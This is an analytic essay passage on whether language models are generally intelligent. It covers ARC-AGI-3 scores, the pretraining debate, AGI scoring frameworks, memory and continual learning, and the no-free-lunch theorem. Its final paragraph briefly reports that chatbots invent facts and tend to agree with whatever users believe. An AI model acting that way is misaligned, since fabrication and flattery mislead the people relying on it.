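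Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a similar prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of each game, an approach he had recommended for years. But he thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He thought the model would probably do best where a computer can check the answer.

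Evidence from later in 2026 doesn't settle this. According to Faisal, the foundation linked the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests to two famous mathematical results that AI systems helped produce: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem. These results are far beyond grid games, so the skills behind them are clearly not limited to those. But computers can check answers in mathematics, so Marcus's view would predict these results too.

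The ARC results give some reason to doubt that a system that does well on one test of fast learning will do well on another. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and 2.6%. The squared score exaggerates the gap, and the harness may have held these models back. Still, both could usually find a rule when given examples but did very badly when they had to discover the rules by acting.

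People can also build much of the ability into the software around a model, called a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one research team designed a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much broader results by having models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what had happened so far. That method is general, but people thought of it, so they deserve some of the credit, as they did with Deep Blue.

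Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system of this kind that runs without internet access on a single graphics card. It uses short series of moves to test its guesses about a game, and records the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. A system can therefore score well on a much smaller budget, but only if its designer built it for these tests.

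This objection is weaker against GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, because the setup contained no strategies for playing the games. It kept the model's reasoning and summarized long histories, as OpenAI's ordinary products do.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Although the model was the more efficient learner by number of moves, it cost about 26 times as much per game. The number of moves is the better measure of learning, because prices change quickly and a tester's fee covers time as well as thinking. However, it leaves out how much thinking each move took.

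Even so, GPT-6 Astra learned a far wider range of things than the rat, which quickly learned one kind of lesson, or the Omniglot program, which learned letters. It learned dozens of games that their designers had tried to make as different from one another as they could. The games all have a grid, turns and a winning state, so learning them is good evidence of general learning ability within that format and weaker evidence of it elsewhere.

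### Should pretraining count as experience?

The action score doesn't count any experience before the first move of a game. By then, a language model has been through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text from a vast collection. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The organizers of BabyLM, a competition for models that train on little text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by age 13, so the model was trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text. If pretraining counts as experience, a model that learns a new game in 50 moves has not learned from little experience.

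Chollet's formula seems to support the objection only when the pretraining data is relevant to the task. The formula divides by priors plus experience, so relevant pretraining lowers the score whichever of the two it counts as. Irrelevant information doesn't count, so the content of the data matters more than its size. A trillion words of recipes and contracts would contribute almost nothing to an invented grid game, while practice on a thousand similar games might contribute most of the solution.

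Outsiders can't easily check this. GPT-6 Astra's results came a little over five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, long enough for a developer to generate many games like the 25 public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against this kind of preparation, and Marcus complains that little is known about how the model works. But the private games differ from the public ones, which would make such practice less useful. Pretraining on general text is not enough by itself to produce a high score, since the models that scored below 1% had also been through enormous amounts of it. It sometimes misled them, as when they took a new game for Tetris.

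Defenders of the models reply that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution gave them brains that readily pick out objects and guess at goals. The adults in the foundation's tests had spent decades using those brains, and many had probably played video games. Children also take in far more than words. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that about 10^15 bytes of visual information reach a child's brain in the first four years, some 50 times the data in the text used to train a large language model.

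There is no agreed way to put a child's experience, what evolution passed on, and a model's training on one scale. Much of what a child sees is repetition, such as the same kitchen every morning, which adds little to experience in Chollet's sense. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed on very much detailed knowledge. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. But a short genome could still specify an excellent way of learning, and evolution used an enormous number of lives to find it.

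Some researchers avoid the problem by training small models from scratch, so that they know exactly what data went in. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one in an hour and a half on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, later reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These results are well below those of the pretrained models, which suggests that learning from little data is still hard when all the training data is counted. However, this test is harsher than the one people face, because these models have never seen anything except ARC puzzles.

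Whether pretraining should count depends on what is being judged, the system's current ability to learn or the whole process that produced it. A doctor who takes ten minutes to understand how a new drug works is a fast learner of pharmacology, even if years of medical school made that possible. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, whatever had prepared it. Judging the whole process, however, means counting all the data. A method that needs trillions of words then looks much less efficient than a human childhood, at least in its use of language.

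This is like the difference between AlphaZero's training procedure and the players it produced. But AlphaZero's finished chess network could not learn anything new, whereas a pretrained language model can learn a game while playing it, though it may not keep the new skill after the game ends.

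## Are today's language models generally intelligent or only widely skilled?

By late 2026, AI systems built on language models had solved mathematical problems that no person had. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the proof came from an internal model, and that the weaker public model, GPT-6 Astra, helped to formalize and check it. This matters for generality because several systems can together have abilities that no single one has.

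In the same month, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined the term, and the AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on many separate tests, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer.

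Success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

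The lower figure needn't mean that the models have large fixed gaps. A test-taker who randomly slips on 3% of tries would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. But 73% of the errors were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. The best models are less reliable with pictures, but on written questions they resemble Ann, the invented agent who solved every task up to a certain difficulty, more than Cal, who failed the easy ones.

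### The case for yes

In February 2026, before most of these results existed, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature) that language models already had general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of mental ability. Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Clear cases give a rough idea of how much is enough, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Everyone makes mistakes and has gaps in their knowledge, so a machine can have general intelligence despite these limits.

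People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines. In the University of California's account of the argument, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
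| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries |

They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, which few people reach. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

The tiers mostly measure level of ability, though the expert tier also requires ability in several fields. A person who makes a great scientific discovery can almost certainly also hold a conversation and plan a journey, but we can't assume the same of an AI system. The Navier–Stokes proof belongs in the third tier, yet by itself it doesn't show whether the system that found it could plan a journey. To show that a model has broad ability, we have to test that same model on many different tasks.

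Chen and colleagues also answer objections about learning and memory, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes two of their answers. In one, they respond to the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is correct about skill, but by Chollet's definition the one-year player is more intelligent. The example also doesn't address the worry that a model with fixed weights may not be able to keep learning in the way both masters can.

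The other objection is that models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and often assert them with confidence. That answers anyone who demands perfect accuracy, but it doesn't address the separate problem of a system that forms no lasting memories.

### What the critics say

Some of the sharpest criticism came from philosophers commenting on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. Tim Maudlin returned to the lookup table, which could give all the right answers without any intelligence. He argues that whether an answer is good evidence of intelligence depends on what produced it. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should stop relying on a glance after learning that people are making convincing fakes. Similarly, a good answer from an unaided person is strong evidence of intelligence because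 a normal human brain produced it.

Maudlin's argument is a good reason not to assume that a model that scores as well as a doctor on medical exams has a doctor's other abilities. It is less convincing as an argument that models have no intelligence. A table of stored answers can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

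Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument is circular. Engineers build language models to produce language that seems thoughtful, so such language can't be the test of whether the models think. This is a fair complaint about the Turing test, but it has less force where something other than a reader's impression decides the result. A proof-checking program rejects a false proof however fluently it is written, and Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

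Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a shift in how Chen and colleagues use the word. Their definition starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But a definition based on human tasks is already centred on humans. They could fix this by leaving out physical tasks, as other definitions do, but the result would then depend on which tasks they kept.

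A third complaint is that models don't form their own goals. Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues had accepted that models don't form independent goals, but compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. The two sides mostly disagree about what "general intelligence" should include. If autonomy is a separate axis, as in Google DeepMind's framework, the oracle can perform at a high level across a wide range of tasks without being autonomous.

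The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* says that claims of AGI confuse performance on tasks with intelligence and redefine AGI. The second charge has some merit, because the 2007 definition of AGI explicitly required learning, whereas breadth and depth can both describe skills that a system already has. But people have defined AGI in several ways, so the term's history doesn't settle which definition to use now.

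The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question because it sees human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". The answer may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Ten abilities and an average

One way to deal with a grab bag is to list what is in it and score each item. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues published in October 2025, does this with ten abilities. They come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence with Carroll's hierarchy. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a well-educated adult's abilities set the standard for full marks:

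| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In the two rows for long-term memory, retrieval means how well a model uses what it already knows, including how often it makes things up. Storage, for which both models scored zero, means whether a model can keep something new, such as the gist of a story, a procedure it can carry out later when someone names it, or a user's correction that it should apply from then on.

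Newer models have superseded GPT-4 and GPT-5, but in August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for those two. The newer models' total scores are unknown, though these models would almost certainly score higher for on-the-spot reasoning, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra worked out the games in ARC-AGI-3.

Suppose a later model had perfect scores for everything except storage. Its total would be 90%, which sounds very close to AGI. That result depends on using the arithmetic mean, which adds up the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. With nine abilities at 100, the two means depend on the tenth like this:

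| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 |

A complete failure in one ability barely lowers the arithmetic mean. It reduces the geometric mean to zero, but a system could then raise its general intelligence score from zero to 63 out of 100 by gaining a barely measurable amount of the missing ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. General intelligence, on this account, requires adequate ability in every area, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. The measure uses a family of averages:

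M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score for one ability, from 0 to 1. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest abilities count for even more. The final score is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (The starting figure for GPT-5 was 58%, a point higher than in the table above.)

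The formula doesn't work for a score of exactly zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. That is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than 0. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's final score by half, to about 36%, even though nobody can measure the difference between memory scores of one millionth and 1% on these tests.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18%. But those puzzles don't test long-term memory, the weakness that lowers the coherence score, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

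Human cases are also evidence against giving one failure so much weight. A person born deaf would score close to zero for auditory processing and so have a very low geometric mean, although deafness has no bearing on whether someone is generally intelligent. Even the arithmetic mean would lower that person's score by up to ten points. A reasonable rule would have to treat some abilities as essential and others as optional, and the ten equal weights don't do this.

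Memory hardly matters for an exam finished in one sitting, but it matters a great deal in a job that lasts a year. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommends reporting the whole profile alongside the total. That seems the best use of the framework, because an employer or a regulator can see from the profile which tasks to worry about, which a total of 57% or 24% doesn't show.

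### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Both totals assume that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. A well-known example of the difficulty is a December 2024 study in which Roy Dayan, Benjamin Uliel and Gal Koplewitz gave chatbots a dementia screening test. It appeared in the Christmas issue of the medical journal The BMJ, which traditionally includes playful research.

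Researchers gave several chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory, attention, language and spatial skill. Doctors usually treat 26 out of 30 as the lowest normal score. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All of them did badly on tasks such as drawing a clock and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The researchers concluded that most of the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment and that older versions, like older patients, tended to do worse.

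A low score usually means that a patient has lost some ability, but it can't mean that for a chatbot like GPT-4, whose weights were the same when it took the test as when training ended. Older versions do worse because developers had less computing power and knowledge when they built them. In an elderly patient, a badly drawn clock can be an early sign of trouble with planning or spatial thinking. These chatbots mainly produced text, so a bad drawing might show only that they had little practice with pictures.

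The memory item causes the opposite problem. The examiner reads out five words and asks for them again after about five minutes. A person has to store the words, but a chatbot can copy them from the conversation text, which is still in its input. A perfect score would therefore show only that it can find words in text. To test storage, an examiner would have to end the conversation and ask for the words in a new one.

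Professional exams raise similar doubts. According to an article excerpted in Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge*, AI models can pass the leading qualifying exam for financial analysts but do poorly on simple tasks that firms give to junior analysts. The exam works for humans because people who pass it have usually learned the simpler skills along the way. The article calls it a "proxy failure" when a test stops tracking the skill it is meant to measure.

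Human tests are still useful despite these problems. A model that proves a theorem or drafts a sound contract has done that task, whatever else it can or can't do. Inferring abilities that the test doesn't directly examine is more doubtful. The evidence for that inference in people comes from correlations among people, and researchers would have to establish it again for machines. *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, a University of Cambridge centre for AI research, describes an alternative in which evaluators would ask whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of placing it on a single scale that leads to human level.

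### Can frozen skills amount to general intelligence?

Even if the tests are valid, a model might pass all of them with skills it acquired during training, after which its weights no longer change. According to this objection, a language model has an enormous number of skills but isn't a general intelligence, because it can't acquire new ones. Natangelo (2025) describes language models as working "without a persistent state", so that each use rebuilds the context from scratch.

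The objection fails to distinguish three ways a system can gain something new. Suppose an AI assistant prepares a firm's accounts and the tax rules change.

| | What happens | What remains tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The assistant reads the new rules in its current input and applies them | Nothing, unless someone supplies the rules again |
| External notes | It saves the rules in a file and looks them up later | The file |
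| Changes to weights | Developers train the model further on the new rules | The knowledge itself, in every later conversation |

Through in-context learning, a model with fixed weights can do much more than remember a fact or repeat what it learned in training. In 2024, Google's Gemini team gave a model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model could then translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games is further evidence of this ability. However, the Gemini team's model can no longer translate Kalamang once the grammar book is removed.

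Notes solve part of this problem. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, and so should count as part of his mind. On that view, a model together with its files can remember things even though the model alone can't.

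A notebook seems better suited to facts than to skills. Otto could write down the rules of tennis, but reading them wouldn't improve his serve. An AI system is less limited in this way because it can write a skill down as a program and run it later. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. The system saved the programs that worked and built new ones out of them. It could still use the whole collection when the researchers moved it to a new world. The system had become better at the game without any change to GPT-4's weights.

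Some knowledge is still hard to put in a file. After seeing thousands of ordinary sets of figures, an experienced accountant may sense that one is suspicious without being able to say why. A note such as "check invoices that look odd" doesn't convey that ability. The system also has to find the right note at the right time, which gets harder as the number of notes grows.

Counting a system's notes as part of its memory can change its score a lot. Fourati considers a case where GPT-5's score for storing memories rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes. By the published formula, its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 56%. Someone who credits the notes to the system and someone who judges the model alone could therefore give the same product scores more than 30 points apart.

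### How far the comparison with amnesia holds

David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which people often fill the gaps with false memories. He doesn't think such a disability stops anyone from being generally intelligent. The comparison is good in several ways. Like the amnesia patient H.M., a model has broad knowledge from the past and reasons well, but can't retain most new facts. Both can use new information while it is in front of them, but fall behind as the world changes.

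If H.M. was generally intelligent after his operation, fixed weights alone can't rule out general intelligence in a model. This is a strong reply to the simplest form of the frozen-skills objection, but some differences between the two cases favor the model and others count against it.

A language model can keep far more information available than H.M., who lost track of a task as soon as he turned to another. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels. Such a model's condition resembles amnesia less within one long session, because it loses the material only when the session ends. It can also read its old notes in seconds, whereas a person would need hours to read a thick notebook.

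On the other hand, H.M. could still learn some things. He got better at tracing a star, and he learned the floor plan of his house. A model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from use. Unless someone saves notes or trains it again, it is no better at tax after a million conversations about it than before the first. If H.M.'s case shows only that general intelligence doesn't require a *normal* ability to form lasting memories, it doesn't settle whether a system that forms none can be generally intelligent.

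The causes also differ. Surgery permanently damaged H.M.'s brain, whereas developers choose to stop training a model and can resume whenever they like.

The objection seems to succeed against the model alone if general intelligence includes lasting learning. If general intelligence means a wide range of abilities at a level comparable to people's, the best models of late 2026 have a good claim to it for mental work that fits into one session or can be continued in later sessions from notes. Their claim is weaker for work in which people improve over months without being able to say what they have learned. A.B., the psychologist with amnesia, kept an IQ of about 120 but never returned to his job.

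### Continual learning in 2026

*Continual learning* means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing the old ones. Keeping the old ones is difficult because a neural network stores all its knowledge and skills in the same set of weights, so training that improves one skill can damage others. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then to add 2. It lost most of the first skill almost as soon as it began learning the second. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

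People who retrain a model periodically can avoid the worst forgetting by mixing old training data with the new. This is slow and expensive, and it doesn't suit a model that should learn from a morning conversation by the afternoon.

Recent experiments have considerably reduced how much language models forget when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught language models new facts and then tested them on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary retraining, but by only 11% when the model had a large bank of separate memory entries and the researchers changed just the entries most closely tied to the new facts.

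Models already learn well in context, and Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use this ability in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They show a model a worked example, record how it answers with that help, and then train the same model to answer that way without the example. This stores the temporary learning in the model's weights, and because the model is imitating its own answers, the training disturbs its other abilities less. One model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

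These results show that a neural network can learn something lasting while its old knowledge stays fixed. But a few skills or a batch of facts is very little compared with what a person learns in a year of work, and errors too small to notice after three rounds of training could build up over three thousand.

The leading developers still release models as fixed versions and replace them with new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra after about two months. Developers have practical reasons for this besides forgetting. One set of weights serves a great many people, so a model that learned from each of them could pass on one person's private information or false beliefs to the rest. Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and those tests would be less informative if the model changed afterwards.

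A developer and its models together form a system that learns, since each version has knowledge that the last one lacked. But people at the company choose the training data, notice what went wrong and decide what to fix. Those people have general intelligence, so the system's ability to learn is poor evidence about the model.

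## Is any intelligence fully general?

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, denies that people are generally intelligent, which arguments about whether language models are generally intelligent usually assume. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer. If he is right, nothing has general intelligence, so every intelligent system is intelligent without it.

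LeCun's case starts from what people do badly. Computers beat them at chess, partly because people can't hold enough possible moves in memory, and a calculator beats them at arithmetic. Many other animals also do some things better than people. On a December 2025 podcast quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun added that people seem general to themselves only because they think of the problems they can grasp, while many others never occur to them.

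This last point is hard to test because nobody can list the problems that people can't imagine. But mathematicians can count every possible problem of a simple kind, including the ones nobody would think to pose.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a hidden rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of two inputs, A and B. A learner sees the answer for A and has to guess the answer for B. There are four possible rules. There are also four ways of guessing, apart from tossing a coin:

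| Answer for A | Answer for B | Guess "same as A" | Guess "opposite of A" | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Each learner is right about two of the four rules, so if all the rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, the same as one that tosses a coin. Seeing A's answer doesn't help, because one of the two rules that fit it gives B a 0 and the other gives B a 1.

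The same thing happens with more inputs and more possible answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the rules that fit what a learner has seen. If there are *n* inputs, each with *k* possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for *m* of them, then k^(n−m) rules fit. For any new input, k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each answer, so each answer is right under one in *k* of them. In the example above, *n* and *k* are 2 and *m* is 1, so two rules fit and they disagree about B.

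This is a simple version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in several forms in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers often choose between methods by holding back some of their data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that Wolpert's conclusion implies that keeping the method that predicts the held-back data worst is just as justified.

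### Why regularities weaken the theorem

The result depends on treating every rule as equally likely. After a million sunrises, someone who believed this would still put the chance of another at 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating rules this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never gave a good reason to accept the assumption.

Even a slight regularity makes some learners more accurate than others. Suppose A and B usually have the same answer, so that the two rules with matching answers have a probability of 0.4 each and the other two have 0.1 each. The learner that guesses "same as A" is now right 80% of the time, the one that guesses "opposite of A" is right 20% of the time, and the other two are still right half the time.

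The real world seems to have a lot of regularity, much of it shared by very different subjects. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this regularity by how far a computer can compress a set of data. Real data sets usually compress well, even though at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be compressed by ten or more bits.

Learners can exploit these patterns even outside the field they were built for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged the numbers into images, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The tables had no visual structure, yet the networks learned patterns that held for new data. The researchers also found that language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before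 any training. A bias towards simplicity therefore seems to help with a wide range of real problems.

A weaker result holds even without the assumption that all rules are equally likely. Every learning algorithm that relies on data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. No such algorithm can be fully general, because each has to favour some patterns over others.

Experience can't supply the original preference, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with an imaginary population of creatures. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the creatures receive a test number, and only those that return the same number survive. After tests with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a rule that gets those three right. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor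 in 19 will pass a test with a new number, which is no better than chance. Natural selection helps with new numbers only if simple rules, such as "return the number you were given", were more common from the start.

Ebtekar and colleagues think this was probably true of real evolution, since molecules can form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones. They also point out that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the reference machine.

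The theorem is a good argument against full generality, but it doesn't show that people are specialists in any ordinary sense. It applies to every learner, so it can't explain the difference between a person and a program that learns only chess. That difference depends on how many real problems fit the assumptions each starts with.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about

On the December 2025 podcast, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that this was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

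Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any computation if suitably programmed. Hassabis also thought it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

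LeCun answered at greater length with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They consider Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards.

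The two sides are using different standards of generality, and there is a third that neither states clearly:

| What "general" requires | Does anything meet it? |
|---|---|
| Success at every possible task | No |
| The ability to learn any computable task, with unlimited time, memory and data | Some very simple programs do |
| The ability to learn a wide range of tasks, with realistic time and data | People do, to a high degree |

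Even an ideal machine cannot succeed at every task because, as Majumdar (2026) notes in *The Relativity of AGI*, there are some that no algorithm can solve. One example is the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

A tiny program can also answer some questions that no intelligent being could work out. For example, someone could choose a long random string of letters and publish only a version scrambled by a method that is practically impossible to reverse. A one-line program that contains the original string can print it. A brilliant mathematician who doesn't know the string has almost no chance of finding it, but that is hardly a reason to think the mathematician lacks general intelligence.

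Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A program could list all possible programs, shortest first, and run each for longer and longer until one reproduces the data. Given unlimited time, memory and data, it could learn any computable pattern. In practice it would learn almost nothing, because there are more than a million trillion programs of just 60 bits. People are impressive because they learn so many things in a few years from limited experience, which is closer to what Hassabis's remark about inventing chess suggests.

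LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that people can't do everything but can learn a great many things. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling something "general" if it has limits, but people commonly do so, as when they call a hospital "general" even though it doesn't treat every illness.

### Does breadth cost too much?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it all on a few tasks or spread it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy for each one falls towards zero, so a specialist should outperform a generalist at its own task. They advise using separate AIs for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

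Training a separate specialist for each task works best when the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of four office jobs takes 25 units of training, including 15 for learning to read. Training four specialists takes 100 units. Training one generalist to do all four jobs takes 55, because the generalist learns to read once and then needs ten more units for each job. For someone who needs only one of the jobs done, a specialist still takes less training, at 25 units.

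Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another when they compete for the same parts of a network. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much breadth reduces performance, and the effect probably varies from one set of tasks to another.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. A system with this could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that are beyond people. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, which makes the idea similar to Chollet's. They don't say what makes a task useful, so anyone applying the definition has to choose the tasks.

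### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject full generality, but they keep the term "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They dispute the idea that all minds fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent. A being can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. People can't sense electric fields in water as some fish do, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single ranking is arbitrary because there is no correct way to list and weight all the goals and environments.

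They call the typical human pattern of abilities *familiar intelligence* and contrast it with *strange intelligence*. AI systems are likely to be strange, combining superhuman results in some areas with mistakes few people would make. "Strange" describes how much a system differs from people, so it doesn't imply lower intelligence. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and a language model is stranger than either.

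The idea builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) calls today's chatbots *savant systems* because they greatly surpass people in some ways and have serious deficits in others. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

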